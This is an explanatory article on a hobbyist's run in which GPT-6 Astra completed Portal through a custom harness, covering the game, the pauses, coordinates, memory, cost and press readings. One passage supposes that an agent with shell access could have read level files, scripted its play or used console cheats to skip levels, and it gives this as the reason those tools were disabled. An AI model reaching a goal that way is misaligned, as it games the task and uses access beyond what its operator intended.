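# GPT-6 Astra's autonomous completion of Portal

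## What happened on 4 and 5 September 2026

On 4 and 5 September 2026, a hobbyist known as cozyblaze connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from the American company OpenAI, to the puzzle game *Portal*. The model played the game from its opening room to its end credits in 23 hours and 43 minutes, and by cozyblaze's account no human touched the controls. Computers have beaten people at games for decades, but usually with programs that engineers built for one game, such as the chess machine Deep Blue. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra for programming, office work and research, and the model could play *Portal* only because cozyblaze wrote software that let it see the game and press the buttons. People who interpret the result differently often disagree about details of the game, or about what cozyblaze gave the model and withheld from it.

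### The game

The American developer Valve released *Portal* in October 2007. The player sees through the eyes of Chell, a woman who wakes in a glass cell in a research laboratory. An artificial intelligence called GLaDOS directs her over loudspeakers through test chambers numbered 00 to 19. The puzzle in each chamber is how to reach the exit.

Chell's only tool is the portal gun, which opens two oval portals, one blue and one orange, on surfaces the player aims at. Anything that enters one portal immediately comes out of the other, however far apart they are. Only one portal of each colour can exist at a time, so a new blue portal replaces the old blue one. In the earliest chambers, the portals are already in place. Chell then finds a gun that fires only blue portals, and she gets the two-colour version in chamber 11.

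Portals can open on flat, pale panels on walls, floors and ceilings, but not on dark metal or glass. Much of the skill lies in working out which of the few usable surfaces will connect where Chell stands to where she needs to be. Each puzzle starts afresh, because a shimmering field at the exit of every chamber closes any open portals and destroys anything she tries to carry out.

The rooms reuse the same few parts. A large floor button keeps a door open while something heavy, usually a cube, rests on it. Chell can pick up the cube, carry it and drop it through a portal. Glowing balls of energy bounce off the walls, kill on contact and fizzle out after a while. The player has to steer one through portals into a socket to power a lift or a moving platform. Some switches hold a door open for only a few seconds. Later chambers add pools of toxic liquid and talking gun turrets.

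Most newcomers have trouble with momentum. An object keeps its speed when it passes through a portal, but its direction changes to match the way the exit faces. If Chell must cross a gap that is too wide to jump, she can put one portal on the floor of a deep pit and the other high on a wall that faces the far ledge, then step off into the pit. She picks up speed as she falls, enters the floor portal and shoots out of the wall sideways, fast enough to clear the gap. A long fall doesn't hurt her, because springs fixed to her lower legs absorb any landing. The player has to see that a fall can carry Chell across a gap, then place both portals accurately and steer in the air.

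After the last numbered chamber, GLaDOS tries to drop Chell into a fire. She escapes with the portal gun and makes her way to GLaDOS's chamber through service corridors and machine rooms, where no signs announce the puzzles and the player must first find out where to go. In the chamber, a countdown runs while GLaDOS floods the room with nerve gas and a rocket launcher fires at Chell. The player has to place portals so that the rockets fly back into GLaDOS and knock parts loose, then carry each part to an incinerator before time runs out. When the last part burns, the laboratory explodes and the credits roll. A person who dies restarts from a recent save. Most people need a few hours for the whole game, or an afternoon according to the technology site tbreak.

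### The model and four terms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026, the day before the run began. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the company trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run up to then. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might come to see the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the best model available for operating a computer through its screen, which is close to what playing *Portal* requires.

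A model of this kind takes in and produces **tokens**, which are small units of text or image data. A text token is about three-quarters of a word, according to a rule of thumb in Fortune (2025). Companies measure and price model use in tokens.

A model can only produce output, so it cannot press a key itself. To act, it makes a **tool call**, a request that outside software carries out before returning the result. In the *Portal* run, a tool call could send a batch of moves, and the result was a new screenshot with the character's position and the camera's direction. The model made 3,336 tool calls before the credits.

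The **harness** is the software around the model that feeds it information, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Here it had two layers. Codex, OpenAI's own software for running models as agents, handled the session, and a controller on cozyblaze's computer passed the model's moves to the game. The controller also froze *Portal* while the model worked out its next move.

A model's **context window** is the amount of material, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once, and a run of nearly 24 hours can exceed it. Hardwareluxx, a German hardware site, gives a total of about 434.8 million tokens for the session. Some 426.4 million of those were earlier material that the harness sent to the model repeatedly, which leaves roughly 8.4 million new tokens. OpenAI reports tests of Astra's recall only up to a million tokens, so the run very probably overflowed the window several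 times. Older models handled this by compaction, in which they summarised the session so far and continued from the summary, at the risk of losing details. For Astra in Codex, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier windows. tbreak reports that the *Portal* run used this system.

### The run

*Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026), an article on the technology site King of Computer Media, gives the most detailed chronology and follows cozyblaze's published project notes. The session started at 5:00 pm San Francisco time on Friday 4 September. cozyblaze gave the model one instruction, to complete *Portal*, and set it to the highest reasoning level, which makes a model reason longest before it acts.

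From then on, the model repeated one loop thousands of times. It received a picture and the character's coordinates, wrote a sequence of turns, steps, jumps and portal shots, and waited while the game carried them out. Then the game froze again and the model looked at what had happened.

At some point OpenAI's service ran short of capacity and the session broke off. It resumed in Fast mode, which OpenAI describes as up to twice as quick, at double the standard price when developers pay by the token. Rocky does not say when the break came, how long it lasted or how much of the game remained. The reported duration of 23 hours and 43 minutes is exactly the time from 5:00 pm to 4:43 pm the next day, so it includes the interruption. Because the game already stood still between moves, the outage should have delayed the model without setting it back. No countdown would have run out and no turret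 would have fired while the service was down.

The credits began at 4:43 pm on Saturday 5 September. According to Rocky, cozyblaze gave the model no further instructions about the game until then, when cozyblaze told it to let the credits play. An agent that has reached its goal may well keep sending commands while its session is open, and a stray key press can skip the ending. cozyblaze announced the result on the social network X the same day.

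It is unclear how often the model failed along the way. Rocky describes it as revising its next steps after each result, and tbreak describes it as repeating actions until it reached the end. Neither they nor Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* names a chamber where it got stuck, or says how many times Chell died or how many attempts the fight with GLaDOS took. The model probably had trouble where a plan must be right before it starts, such as with the doors on short timers, the energy balls and the rockets in the last room, but this is a guess based on the game's design.

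The model made 3,336 calls to complete twenty chambers and the escape. Even if the escape took a third of them, the model averaged more than a hundred calls per chamber. It would have needed well under a hundred calls in total if it had solved each chamber with one or two plans. Some calls may have only turned the camera, but the total suggests that the model advanced in small steps and corrected often, rather than working out the whole solution before it started each chamber.

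The other total suggests fewer setbacks than that number might imply. With the pauses cut out, the run lasts about two hours, which is quick for a first-time player. If only the pauses were cut, there was little time for long wandering or dozens of failed attempts at the same jump. Tom's Hardware says the pauses were removed from the video but also calls it a highlights reel, so some failed attempts may have been cut too. The complete recordings would show whether they were.

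### What cozyblaze withheld, and what "autonomously" covers

The headlines say that the model finished the game "autonomously" or "on its own". By Rocky's account, cozyblaze gave it no walkthrough or puzzle hints and never took over the character. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* also reports no walkthrough or scripted help, and adds that the model played the full three-dimensional game, not a text version simplified for a language model. Hardwareluxx rightly attributes the claim of no manual intervention during play to the developer's own statement, since nobody else could vouch for it.

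cozyblaze also disabled three things that Codex can otherwise offer a model: web search, the general shell and the browser. The reason for the first and the last is plain enough, because the web is full of *Portal* walkthroughs and videos. The shell matters at least as much. It is a command line, through which a model can read files and run programs on the computer. An agent with a shell could have looked through the game's files for the layout of a chamber, or written a program to do the playing. It might also have found a way to the game's developer console, where a typed command loads any level and another lets the player fly through walls. Without these tools, the only way to the credits led through the rooms. What the model had learned about *Portal* in training stayed where it was, as Hardwareluxx points out, since no setting switches that off.

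"Autonomous" here means that the model made the decisions inside the game. For almost a full day, working from a single instruction, it chose where to look and walk, which panels to shoot, when to jump and what to try after a failure. This is more autonomy than in many demonstrations of AI agents, where a person steps in whenever the agent stalls.

The model's autonomy did not extend to the conditions of play. Before the start, cozyblaze had written the controller, decided that the model would receive exact coordinates along with the pictures, and arranged for the game to wait between moves. *Portal* itself ran in an altered environment, with a package called Source Unpack 2.6 and a patched copy of SourcePauseTool, a plugin that can freeze games built on Valve's Source engine. During the run, the session also had to be restored after the outage and put into Fast mode. Rocky does not say who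 or what did this, but it was probably a person. If so, the 23 hours and 43 minutes included some human intervention, although restarting a session gives no help with a puzzle. It may therefore be more accurate to say that the model played without human help than that it ran without human attention.

### The public record

cozyblaze published more than most people do who post a feat of this kind. There is an edited video of about two hours, and there are full recordings that, according to Tom's Hardware, add up to about 24. On the code-sharing site GitHub, cozyblaze released the controller, the changes to SourcePauseTool, the settings of the test and a cleaned log of the session. Instructions explain how to repeat the run on a Windows computer.

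The edited video spread furthest, and it is misleading on its own. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra finaliza el videojuego Portal de principio a fin* (2026) compares the character's movements to those of an aimbot, a cheat program that aims for the player in shooting games. The movements look similar because the model specified each camera turn numerically and the controller carried it out, so the view snaps to its target without wobbling. The video also leaves out the minutes of computation between bursts of movement. Infobae explains this, but a viewer who sees only the clip will see what looks like superhuman reflexes, which the run gives no evidence of.

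Everything known about the run comes from cozyblaze's own records. No referee watched it, and the press reports repeat the same figures, sometimes inaccurately. Infobae writes that cozyblaze had to pay $571.18, while Tom's Hardware reports the later clarification that a $200 Codex Pro subscription covered the usage. Several outlets give the number of tool calls as 3,336, but they are all repeating one count, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

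This is a bigger concern for some claims than for others. The recordings make it easy to check that some program played from the first chamber to the credits, and 24 hours of footage that fits a log of more than 3,000 calls would be laborious to fake. They don't show as clearly how the instruction was worded, which tools were disabled, or whether anyone helped. The evidence for those claims is the settings and the log, and cozyblaze cleaned the log before publishing it. Removing account details or private file paths is ordinary practice, and nothing suggests a worse motive. A successful repeat by someone else using the published code could not prove what happened on those two days, but it would make the account much easier to believe.

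## Three readings of the result

The outlets that reported cozyblaze's run accept that GPT-6 Astra reached the credits without anyone taking over the controls, that the game was paused while the model worked, and that the usage came to $571.18 at API prices. They disagree about what one finished playthrough shows. Some writers see a step towards a single agent that can play many games. Others see a capable model finishing a thoroughly documented game with substantial help from its setup. A third group is struck mainly by how slow and expensive the run was. These readings can overlap, and tbreak makes both of the sceptical points in one article.

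### One agent for many games

cozyblaze claims less than the headlines do. The post on X that announced the result, which Rocky reproduces, expresses pleasure at the progress and surprise that it came so soon. It then recalls that one of OpenAI's technical goals in 2016 was to "solve a wide variety of games using a single agent".

That goal was a long way off at the time. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could play only Go. A single agent for many games would need skills that carry over between them, such as working out a game's objective, noticing that a plan has failed and trying something else. For that goal, the result matters mainly because a general-purpose model chose the moves and cozyblaze supplied no program for solving *Portal*. Completing the game is weak evidence on its own, since a recording of the right key presses could do the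 same.

cozyblaze also says where the claim stops. According to Tom's Hardware, cozyblaze concedes that many problems remain and that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark, but says that watching it "feels like a small glimpse of that original vision becoming real". A benchmark sets the same tasks under fixed conditions, so that people can compare the scores of different models. Here one model made one published run, and the conditions changed partway through, when the session resumed in Fast mode. None of this counts against calling the run a glimpse, because that only means it resembled what OpenAI had described. It does mean that the run can't measure how close OpenAI has come to the goal.

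Mark Tyson goes further in his Tom's Hardware report, calling the run a remarkable step forward and a convincing demonstration of "multimodal" intelligence, which works with images as well as text. He argues that the model had to map three-dimensional spaces and understand the puzzles before it could plan a solution. This is probably the best argument for the hopeful reading. A jump that relies on momentum fails if the player misjudges where a wall is, which way a portal faces or how long to hold a key, and a model that reaches the credits has got all of these right at once many times. But Tyson assumes that the model worked the puzzles out rather than remembering them, and the model received coordinates that reduced the mapping it had to do. His argument better supports the claim that the model could carry out a plan than the claim that it understood the puzzles.

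Tyson also points out that such systems were failing at much older games as recently as 2025, when ChatGPT lost at chess to a program for the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. Infobae makes a similar comparison with ClaudePlaysPokemon, a channel on the streaming site Twitch. About a year and a half before the *Portal* run, viewers there watched Anthropic's model Claude get stuck in a Pokémon game and sometimes undo its own progress. Performance has improved since then, but these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the model, because the games and the software around each model also differed. A fairer test would give an older model the same controller and game.

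Daniel Zlatev of Notebookcheck gives the boldest reading, that the result is a real step towards the universal game-playing agent OpenAI has talked about for a decade. He goes beyond the evidence when he calls the environment unfamiliar. Astra may never have moved through Portal's rooms before, but its training data very probably included walkthroughs describing them.

Zlatev also puts Astra "in a league of its own" for spatial reasoning in a physics-driven game. He cites no attempt at *Portal* by any other model. Instead he describes what rival companies have concentrated on: computer use and programming at Anthropic, work across browsers and apps at Google, and efficient reasoning and coding at the Chinese company DeepSeek. These priorities don't show what the companies' models could do with cozyblaze's controller. Nor does a focus on computer use distinguish Claude from Astra, since OpenAI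 advertises Astra for the same skill.

Other companies' models do solve puzzle games. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers *Baba Is You*, where the player changes each level's rules by pushing the blocks they are written on. Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's model. The game takes place on a flat grid and requires no aiming or timing, so Claude's success there leaves Zlatev's narrower claim about three-dimensional physics untested.

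### A documented game and a helpful setup

Hardwareluxx reports the same achievement and lists the conditions: the pauses, the modified game, the position data and whatever Astra had learned about *Portal* in training. The list shows how many things besides the model's reasoning could have contributed to the result, though Hardwareluxx doesn't conclude that it is worthless.

The pauses changed the game most visibly. Mein-MMO, a German gaming site, wrote in *Nutzer lässt ChatGPT das erste Portal ganz alleine durchspielen* that the setup turned an action-heavy puzzle game into something like turn-based strategy. *Portal* is partly a test of dexterity for a person. A newcomer may see at once where both portals should go and still miss the panel while falling past it. Astra could take as long as it needed to plan the same shot, but it couldn't correct an action plan that was already running,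 as a person would by nudging the mouse, so the pauses didn't remove every timing problem.

*GPT-6 Astra самостоятельно прошла Portal без помощи человека*, on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, reports that the latest version of cozyblaze's system also gave the model the player's coordinates. Before the run, cozyblaze also updated the system to use Astra's new way of managing a long session. If earlier versions lacked the coordinates, as the wording suggests, cozyblaze had been improving the system for some time. Part of the announced progress may therefore have come from better software around the model.

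Rocky writes that people can tell where their character is from the screen, whereas Astra also needs the exact position. But the run can't show that Astra needed the position, because Astra received it throughout.

Some reports leave out the help that makes Hardwareluxx hesitate. *Od práce k zábavě*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, says the model had no walkthrough or other aid. It also puts the number of commands at about 6,600, roughly twice the figure cozyblaze published. *Le modèle d'IA GPT-6 Astra bat Portal*, on the French site Developpez.com, says the model relied on screenshots alone.

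tbreak puts the case about prior exposure, which is whatever a model may have learned about a game from walkthroughs and other text in its training data. It calls *Portal* "a particularly forgiving test" for a model that has such exposure, because people have documented its rooms, mechanics and solutions so extensively. On this view the run shows that Astra can combine pictures, coordinates and repeated actions until it reaches the end of a known puzzle game. It doesn't show that Astra can solve an unfamiliar game from scratch. tbreak adds that finishing a familiar game is a narrower test than the professional benchmarks that OpenAI itself reports.

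Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra completó Portal solo (y costó US$571)* on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, takes a milder position, arguing that prior knowledge does not diminish the achievement but does qualify how far the model solved each puzzle "from scratch". Reader comments on PlayGround.ru are split in the same way. One reader asks whether the model already knew how to finish the game or had guides, and says it would be different if it had worked only from the picture. Another thinks finishing *Portal* from screenshots is impressive regardless.

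The sceptics are right that both the setup and the documentation would make success easier, and without a run that lacks one or the other, nobody can tell how much was left for the model to do. But neither is enough to finish the game. A walkthrough may include an instruction to put a portal high on the far wall, but not the number of degrees to turn from wherever the character is standing, and coordinates don't identify the right wall. Astra still had to combine the instructions with the coordinates thousands of times, so Blanco's position seems closer to the evidence than a flat dismissal.

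### Slow and expensive play

News outlets disagree on whether $571.18 is a lot. Tom's Hardware writes that the feat cost "just" $571, and Developpez.com uses "only". Mein-MMO puts its "only" in ironic quotation marks. For tbreak, the cost is "the awkward part", since the usage was worth far more than a copy of *Portal* and, by its reckoning, more than many gaming PCs. PlayGround.ru makes the same comparison and concludes that this is probably not the best way to play games.

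This is sound advice for someone who wants to see the end of *Portal*, but it is less convincing as a criticism of an experiment. cozyblaze wanted to find out whether a general model could finish the game, which a walkthrough can't show. tbreak partly concedes this by joking that a walkthrough would have involved "less research for the model".

Blanco has a better argument, because it doesn't depend on comparing the cost of an experiment with a shop price. An agent goes through many rounds of looking and acting in a long task, so the total cost depends on the number of rounds as well as the price of a token. Blanco thinks this should matter more than the list price to a company considering agents for its own work. Infobae also attributes the cost to the number of calls. If Astra needs thousands of them to get through a game that most people finish in an afternoon, it may need just as many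 for an office task of similar length, where somebody will expect the agent to be cheaper than a person.

The same writers are wary of the edited video because it hides how slowly Astra played, and the clip did cause confusion. The summary of *Le modèle d'IA GPT-6 Astra bat Portal* says the game "officially" lasted about two hours, then adds that thinking time stretched the experiment to almost a day. Blanco says the play resembles an aimbot but is closer to the opposite, and Astra did react far more slowly than a person.

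Some complaints about the price rest on mistakes. Mein-MMO, like Infobae, wrongly says that cozyblaze had to pay the $571.18. It also mistakes the 3,336 tool calls for tokens, which would make a single token cost about 17 cents. OpenAI charges $10 for a million input tokens, according to Hardwareluxx. These errors make the run look stranger than it was, but the play was still inefficient.

A first success need not be efficient, and later models often do the same task with less effort. TweakTown reports that OpenAI's o3 model took 18,184 steps to complete *Pokémon Red*, while GPT-5, released a few months later, took 6,470. If *Portal* followed the same course, the cost that tbreak objects to would soon fall.

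The Pokémon figures support this only in part. They count steps, and each step may cost more with a newer model. Hardwareluxx puts the increase in API cost from OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra at almost two and a half times. GPT-5 was also still very slow by human standards. TweakTown equates its 6,470 steps to nearly a week of non-stop play, against a human record of 1 hour and 44 minutes. Still, the trend is a good reason not to treat $571.18 as a permanent price. Infobae leaves open whether costs will fall far enough to matter, and one *Portal* run isn't enough to settle the question.

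### Four questions that divide the readings

Much of the disagreement is about four partly independent questions. For example, if the same run cost five dollars next year, the doubts about prior exposure would be just as strong.

1. **How much did the setup help?** Tyson and Zlatev treat the pauses as a way round a slow model, and Zlatev calls them a clever one. For Hardwareluxx they are among the conditions that qualify the result. A run without the coordinates, or with shorter pauses, would show how much the model depended on them.

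2. **Did the model solve the puzzles or remember the solutions?** Zlatev's case needs the environment to be unfamiliar, and tbreak's case rests on its being well known. The answer could differ from chamber to chamber, and a model that remembers the idea behind a puzzle may still have to work out how to carry it out.

3. **What did the run cost, and compared with what?** The same $571.18 is high next to a copy of the game and low next to many research budgets. The $200 subscription that covered the usage complicates the comparison further.

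4. **Does finishing *Portal* say anything about other games?** cozyblaze's hope depends on this more than on anything else, and a single game is thin evidence for it. Better evidence may come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Those games are turn-based by design, so they test how well a model copes with new rules but not whether it can time a jump.

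## How the model saw and controlled the game, and how much the setup helped

GPT-6 Astra played *Portal* from still images and wrote out its moves in advance while the game was paused. A human player sees continuous motion and uses the mouse to correct each movement while making it. cozyblaze's setup handled part of what a human player does with eyes and hands, but it also removed some things that human players rely on.

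### One cycle of play

Each cycle begins with *Portal* frozen. The model then receives a screenshot, Chell's coordinates and the camera's angle, according to Rocky. The coordinates give her position in the level, including how high up she is, in the game's own unit of length. The camera's angle shows which way she is facing and how far up or down she is looking.

The controller shrinks its automatic screenshots to a height of 360 pixels, a third of that of full HD. This saves tokens but loses detail. Assuming the view covers about 60 degrees from top to bottom, one degree near the centre takes up five or six pixels. That is plenty for a wall panel across the room, but a switch at the far end of a long hall might be only a few pixels wide.

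The model then writes an action plan, a timed sequence of moves. It can turn the view by a chosen amount, hold a direction key for a chosen time, jump, crouch, pick up an object or fire a portal. According to Rocky, a plan can have up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds of play.

Codex sends the plan as a tool call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets models call outside tools. Hardwareluxx mentions a local MCP server, a program on cozyblaze's computer that receives such calls. The protocol only carries messages and contains nothing about *Portal*. The controller passes the moves to the modified SourcePauseTool, which unfreezes the game and feeds them in. *Portal* then runs at normal speed, so Chell falls, doors close and turrets fire as they would for any player. After the last move, the plugin freezes the game again, and the controller sends the model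 a new screenshot and position.

Tom's Hardware quotes cozyblaze's description: "The game stays paused while the model thinks." The model also can't think while the game is running, so if a door closes earlier than expected, Chell keeps walking into it until the plan ends.

This would be a serious weakness if the model made long plans, but it seems to have kept them short. It played for about two hours over 3,336 calls, an average of roughly two seconds per call, so it can rarely have come near the 99-second limit.

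The model also had less information than a human player has. None of the reports mentions sound, which lets a person hear a turret before seeing it and hear a timed switch ticking down. A still picture doesn't show which way an energy ball is flying, so the model would need two pictures, taken a known time apart, to work that out. A person who plays for two hours at 60 frames a second sees 432,000 pictures, whereas Astra saw a few thousand.

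### A worked example: crossing a gap with momentum

The jump that most newcomers find difficult illustrates what the setup supplied and what it left to the model. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and there is no report that Astra did this calculation.

Chell stands at the edge of a pit 300 units deep. She wants to reach a ledge that begins 450 units out from a wall. A pale panel is high on that wall, with its centre 192 units above the ledge. She can put the orange portal on the panel and the blue one on the floor of the pit, then step off the edge.

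Her speed at the bottom depends on the height of the fall, *h*, and on the strength of gravity, *g*:

v = √(2gh)

Gravity in *Portal* is usually given as 600 units per second squared, so a fall of 300 units takes one second and ends at √(2 × 600 × 300) = 600 units per second. Passing through the portals changes Chell's direction but not her speed, so she leaves the wall sideways at 600 units per second.

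From then on she falls again, starting with no downward speed. The time she takes to drop the height *H* from the panel to the ledge is

t = √(2H/g) = √(2 × 192 / 600) = 0.8 seconds

In 0.8 seconds at 600 units per second she travels 480 units, which clears the gap with 30 to spare.

Putting the two formulas together gives the distance directly:

d = v × t = √(2gh) × √(2H/g) = 2√(hH)

Gravity cancels out of the formula. If the true setting were 800, Chell would fly faster and land sooner, but in the same place. A player with the wrong value for gravity could therefore still choose the right panel, and would make mistakes only on moves that depend on timing. Crossing a gap twice as wide requires a fall four times as deep, if the upper portal stays where it is.

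As an action plan, the jump might look like this:

1. Turn 90 degrees left and 22 degrees up, and fire the orange portal at the panel.
2. Turn back, look steeply down and fire the blue portal at the pit floor just beyond the edge.
3. Hold the forward key until Chell steps off, then release it.
4. Wait 1.8 seconds, one for the fall and 0.8 for the flight.

The 22 degrees come from the panel's position, which in this example is 320 units away and 128 units above Chell's eyes. Aiming at only 15 degrees would put the portal about 40 units lower, so she would fly 427 units and drop into the gap. An aiming error of six or seven degrees is therefore enough to make the jump fail, even if the player fully understands how to do it.

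The calculation leaves out the size of Chell's body, her small forward speed as she steps off, and any steering in the air. In a real chamber these could easily use up the 30-unit margin, so a first attempt might well fail.

A careful player would split the four steps across several plans. After firing the orange portal, the model can end the plan and check in the next screenshot that the portal opened in the right place. It can do the same with the blue one. It may also be able to split the flight across plans, because cozyblaze says the game freezes when a plan ends and doesn't mention that Chell has to be on the ground. If so, a plan could end half a second after she left the wall, and she would stay frozen in midair while the model compared her position with the ledge and chose which way to steer.

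### Pauses

cozyblaze could not have left out the pauses, because the model reasons far too slowly to keep up with the game. Even with the outage included in the total, the model spent an average of more than 20 seconds on each call while the game stood still. In a live game it would have had two or three looks a minute. A turret needs far less time than that to kill Chell, and some doors stay open for only a few seconds.

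The pauses removed the need for quick reactions, and probably helped in other ways too. If the model can freeze the game while Chell is in mid-air or an energy ball is between two positions, it can break nearly any fast sequence into slow decisions, though this takes more calls. The countdown in the last room also stopped while the model considered where the next rocket would go. The pauses helped more than the edited video may suggest, since Chell seems to be in constant danger in it.

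The pauses did not undo mistakes or show the model what to do next. A plan that takes Chell into toxic liquid kills her however long the model spent on it.

Earlier attempts at video games show that time to think is not enough by itself. In 2025, researchers tried leading models on ten popular games from the 1990s, giving them only the raw picture and a short description of the goal and controls. The models rarely got past the opening of a game. Their slow responses were one of the main reasons, so the researchers added a version in which the game paused for each answer. The best model of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, still completed less than 2% of that version. Models have improved greatly since, so the figure doesn't show how well Astra would do on those games. But it suggests that a pause does little for a model that can't read a scene or keep to a plan.

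### Coordinates

It is harder to judge how much the coordinates helped, because nobody has published a run without them. They gave only Chell's position, so the model still had to recognise switches, tell panels that accept portals from those that don't, and notice ledges.

But knowing Chell's exact position can help a model work out where objects are. Suppose a switch is straight ahead. Chell steps 100 units to the right without turning, and the switch now appears 14 degrees to the left of centre. Its distance must be 100 / tan 14°, or about 400 units. Surveyors use the same method, which here locates the switch in three dimensions from two flat pictures. A person can judge the distance by eye, but a model that has to write "hold forward for 1.6 seconds" needs the number.

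Coordinates also make failures easier to diagnose. If a plan should have moved Chell 200 units and her position changed by only 120, something blocked her. If her position jumps across the room, she has gone through a portal. If it jumps back to the start of the chamber, she has probably died. These events could be easy to miss in a small still image, especially since many of the laboratory's rooms look similar.

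Astra may be unusually good at using this kind of information. ARC Prize studied the notes the model kept while playing unfamiliar two-dimensional games and found that it had developed its own compact shorthand. One entry records the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. Astra had to work out the player's position and direction from the grid in those games, but in *Portal* cozyblaze's controller supplied both in every cycle.

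The coordinates probably helped the model a good deal with measuring but very little with understanding the game. Without them, it might have got stuck in an early chamber if it judged distances poorly from pictures. If it could already judge distances well enough to correct itself after a miss, the coordinates may only have saved some calls.

### Exact input

Infobae attributes the precision of Chell's movements to the model acting with millimetre accuracy, without a human player's reaction times or errors. This is true of the execution, but Astra could still misjudge a shot as a person can. If it specified a turn of 22 degrees when the correct angle was 15, the controller would turn Chell exactly 22 degrees.

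Exact input probably helped most after a failure. Astra could send the same plan again with one number changed and see what difference it made, whereas a person retrying a missed jump would also slightly vary the run-up, take-off and aim. Together with coordinates that show how far short the last attempt fell, this makes trial and error much more efficient. People who make tool-assisted speedruns work similarly, writing out a game's inputs in advance and adjusting them until the result is right.

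Exact input is also the hardest aid to call unfair, because any program that plays a game through software sends exact commands. A model that moved an ordinary mouse pointer would send exact distances too. To make the input less exact, cozyblaze would have had to add errors on purpose.

A frozen screen, a set of coordinates and a perfectly steady aim don't reveal that a fall can carry Chell across a gap. The model had to supply solutions like this, wherever it got them from. Even so, tests of a less visible part of the harness show that the setup mattered.

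### Memory over a day of play

A model does not remember anything between calls, so the harness has to resend whatever the model should still know. After enough calls, the full session no longer fits in the context window. Suppose the model learns early in a chamber that it can't hit a certain panel from the entrance and has to shoot from a platform on the left. Whether the model still has that information a hundred calls later depends on how the harness manages memory.

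The crudest method is rolling truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest messages to make room. Once the discovery is dropped, the model may go back to the entrance and try the shot again. Compaction preserves the point about the platform if the summary is good, but a poor summary may reduce it to "tried several panels". When the window fills again, the model summarises that summary along with everything since, so any detail left out the first time is permanently lost.

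OpenAI's newer method for Astra in Codex avoids this repeated compression. The model's notes pass unsummarised from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for things it never wrote down, including the results of old tool calls. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that loses track of why a fix failed. A missed jump in Portal is similar, because it seems unimportant afterwards until the model is about to repeat it.

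Searching also helps only if the model suspects that there is something to find. OpenAI mentions messages and tool outputs in its description, but not whether the model can search old pictures. If it can't, the coordinates may have made up for this in *Portal*, since a note that gives a switch's position in numbers is useful without the picture. At launch, users had to turn the feature on in Codex's configuration file, so if the run used it, as tbreak reports, cozyblaze chose it deliberately.

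*Portal* probably requires less memory than its length might suggest. Each chamber starts afresh, so solving it rarely depends on what Chell did in the last one. Knowledge of the controls, such as how far she walks in a second, does carry over, but it fits in a few lines.

The model may often not have needed the notes within a single chamber. Each call added about 2,500 new tokens on average, so a hundred calls would add about 250,000. OpenAI tested Astra's recall up to a million tokens, and if the context window in Codex was anywhere near that size, the full record of a typical chamber would have fitted inside it. The notes would then have mattered mainly in chambers that took several hundred calls, and in the long escape through the service corridors, where a player can wander back into rooms already searched.

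A long run can also stall because the model stops to ask a question. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says Astra generally stays coherent on long tasks better than earlier models, but is also more inclined to ask for clarification and may stop where the user expected it to continue. The guide suggests a standing instruction to keep going until the task is complete. This tendency did not stop the *Portal* run, and the published settings should show whether they included such an instruction.

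### What a change of harness did in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence that a harness can change a result without adding any knowledge of the game. Its unfamiliar two-dimensional games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that people can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 38% does not mean the model solved 38% of the games.

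In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, its model at the time, had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark even though the model had finished several commercial video games and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also used rolling truncation, which deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early experiments too.

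OpenAI ran the same model on the benchmark's public games, but retained its reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The model spent less time reasoning before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it could follow a strategy over many moves. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

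OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and it uses the same two settings in its own products. It also reports only their combined gain, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But ARC Prize later tested Astra itself under both kinds of harness and also found a large gap, with best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. On the tests that succeeded under both, the harness with OpenAI's memory features used 49% fewer tokens.

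ARC Prize has a good reason for keeping the plainer harness as well, since differences in scores are easier to attribute to the models when every company's model runs with the same minimal software. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings from its own products because, it argues, these best match real-world use in ChatGPT and Codex. Both approaches are valid, but they measure different things. Like the tests OpenAI recommends, the *Portal* run shows only what Astra can do with software that suits it.

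The *Portal* setup contained no solutions, but it could still have mattered a lot. The two settings in the ARC experiment contained no solutions either, and they nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. cozyblaze's harness may therefore have decided whether Astra finished *Portal* at all. The run is also consistent with the more favourable view that the better ARC settings only revealed an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol already had and a clumsy harness had hidden.

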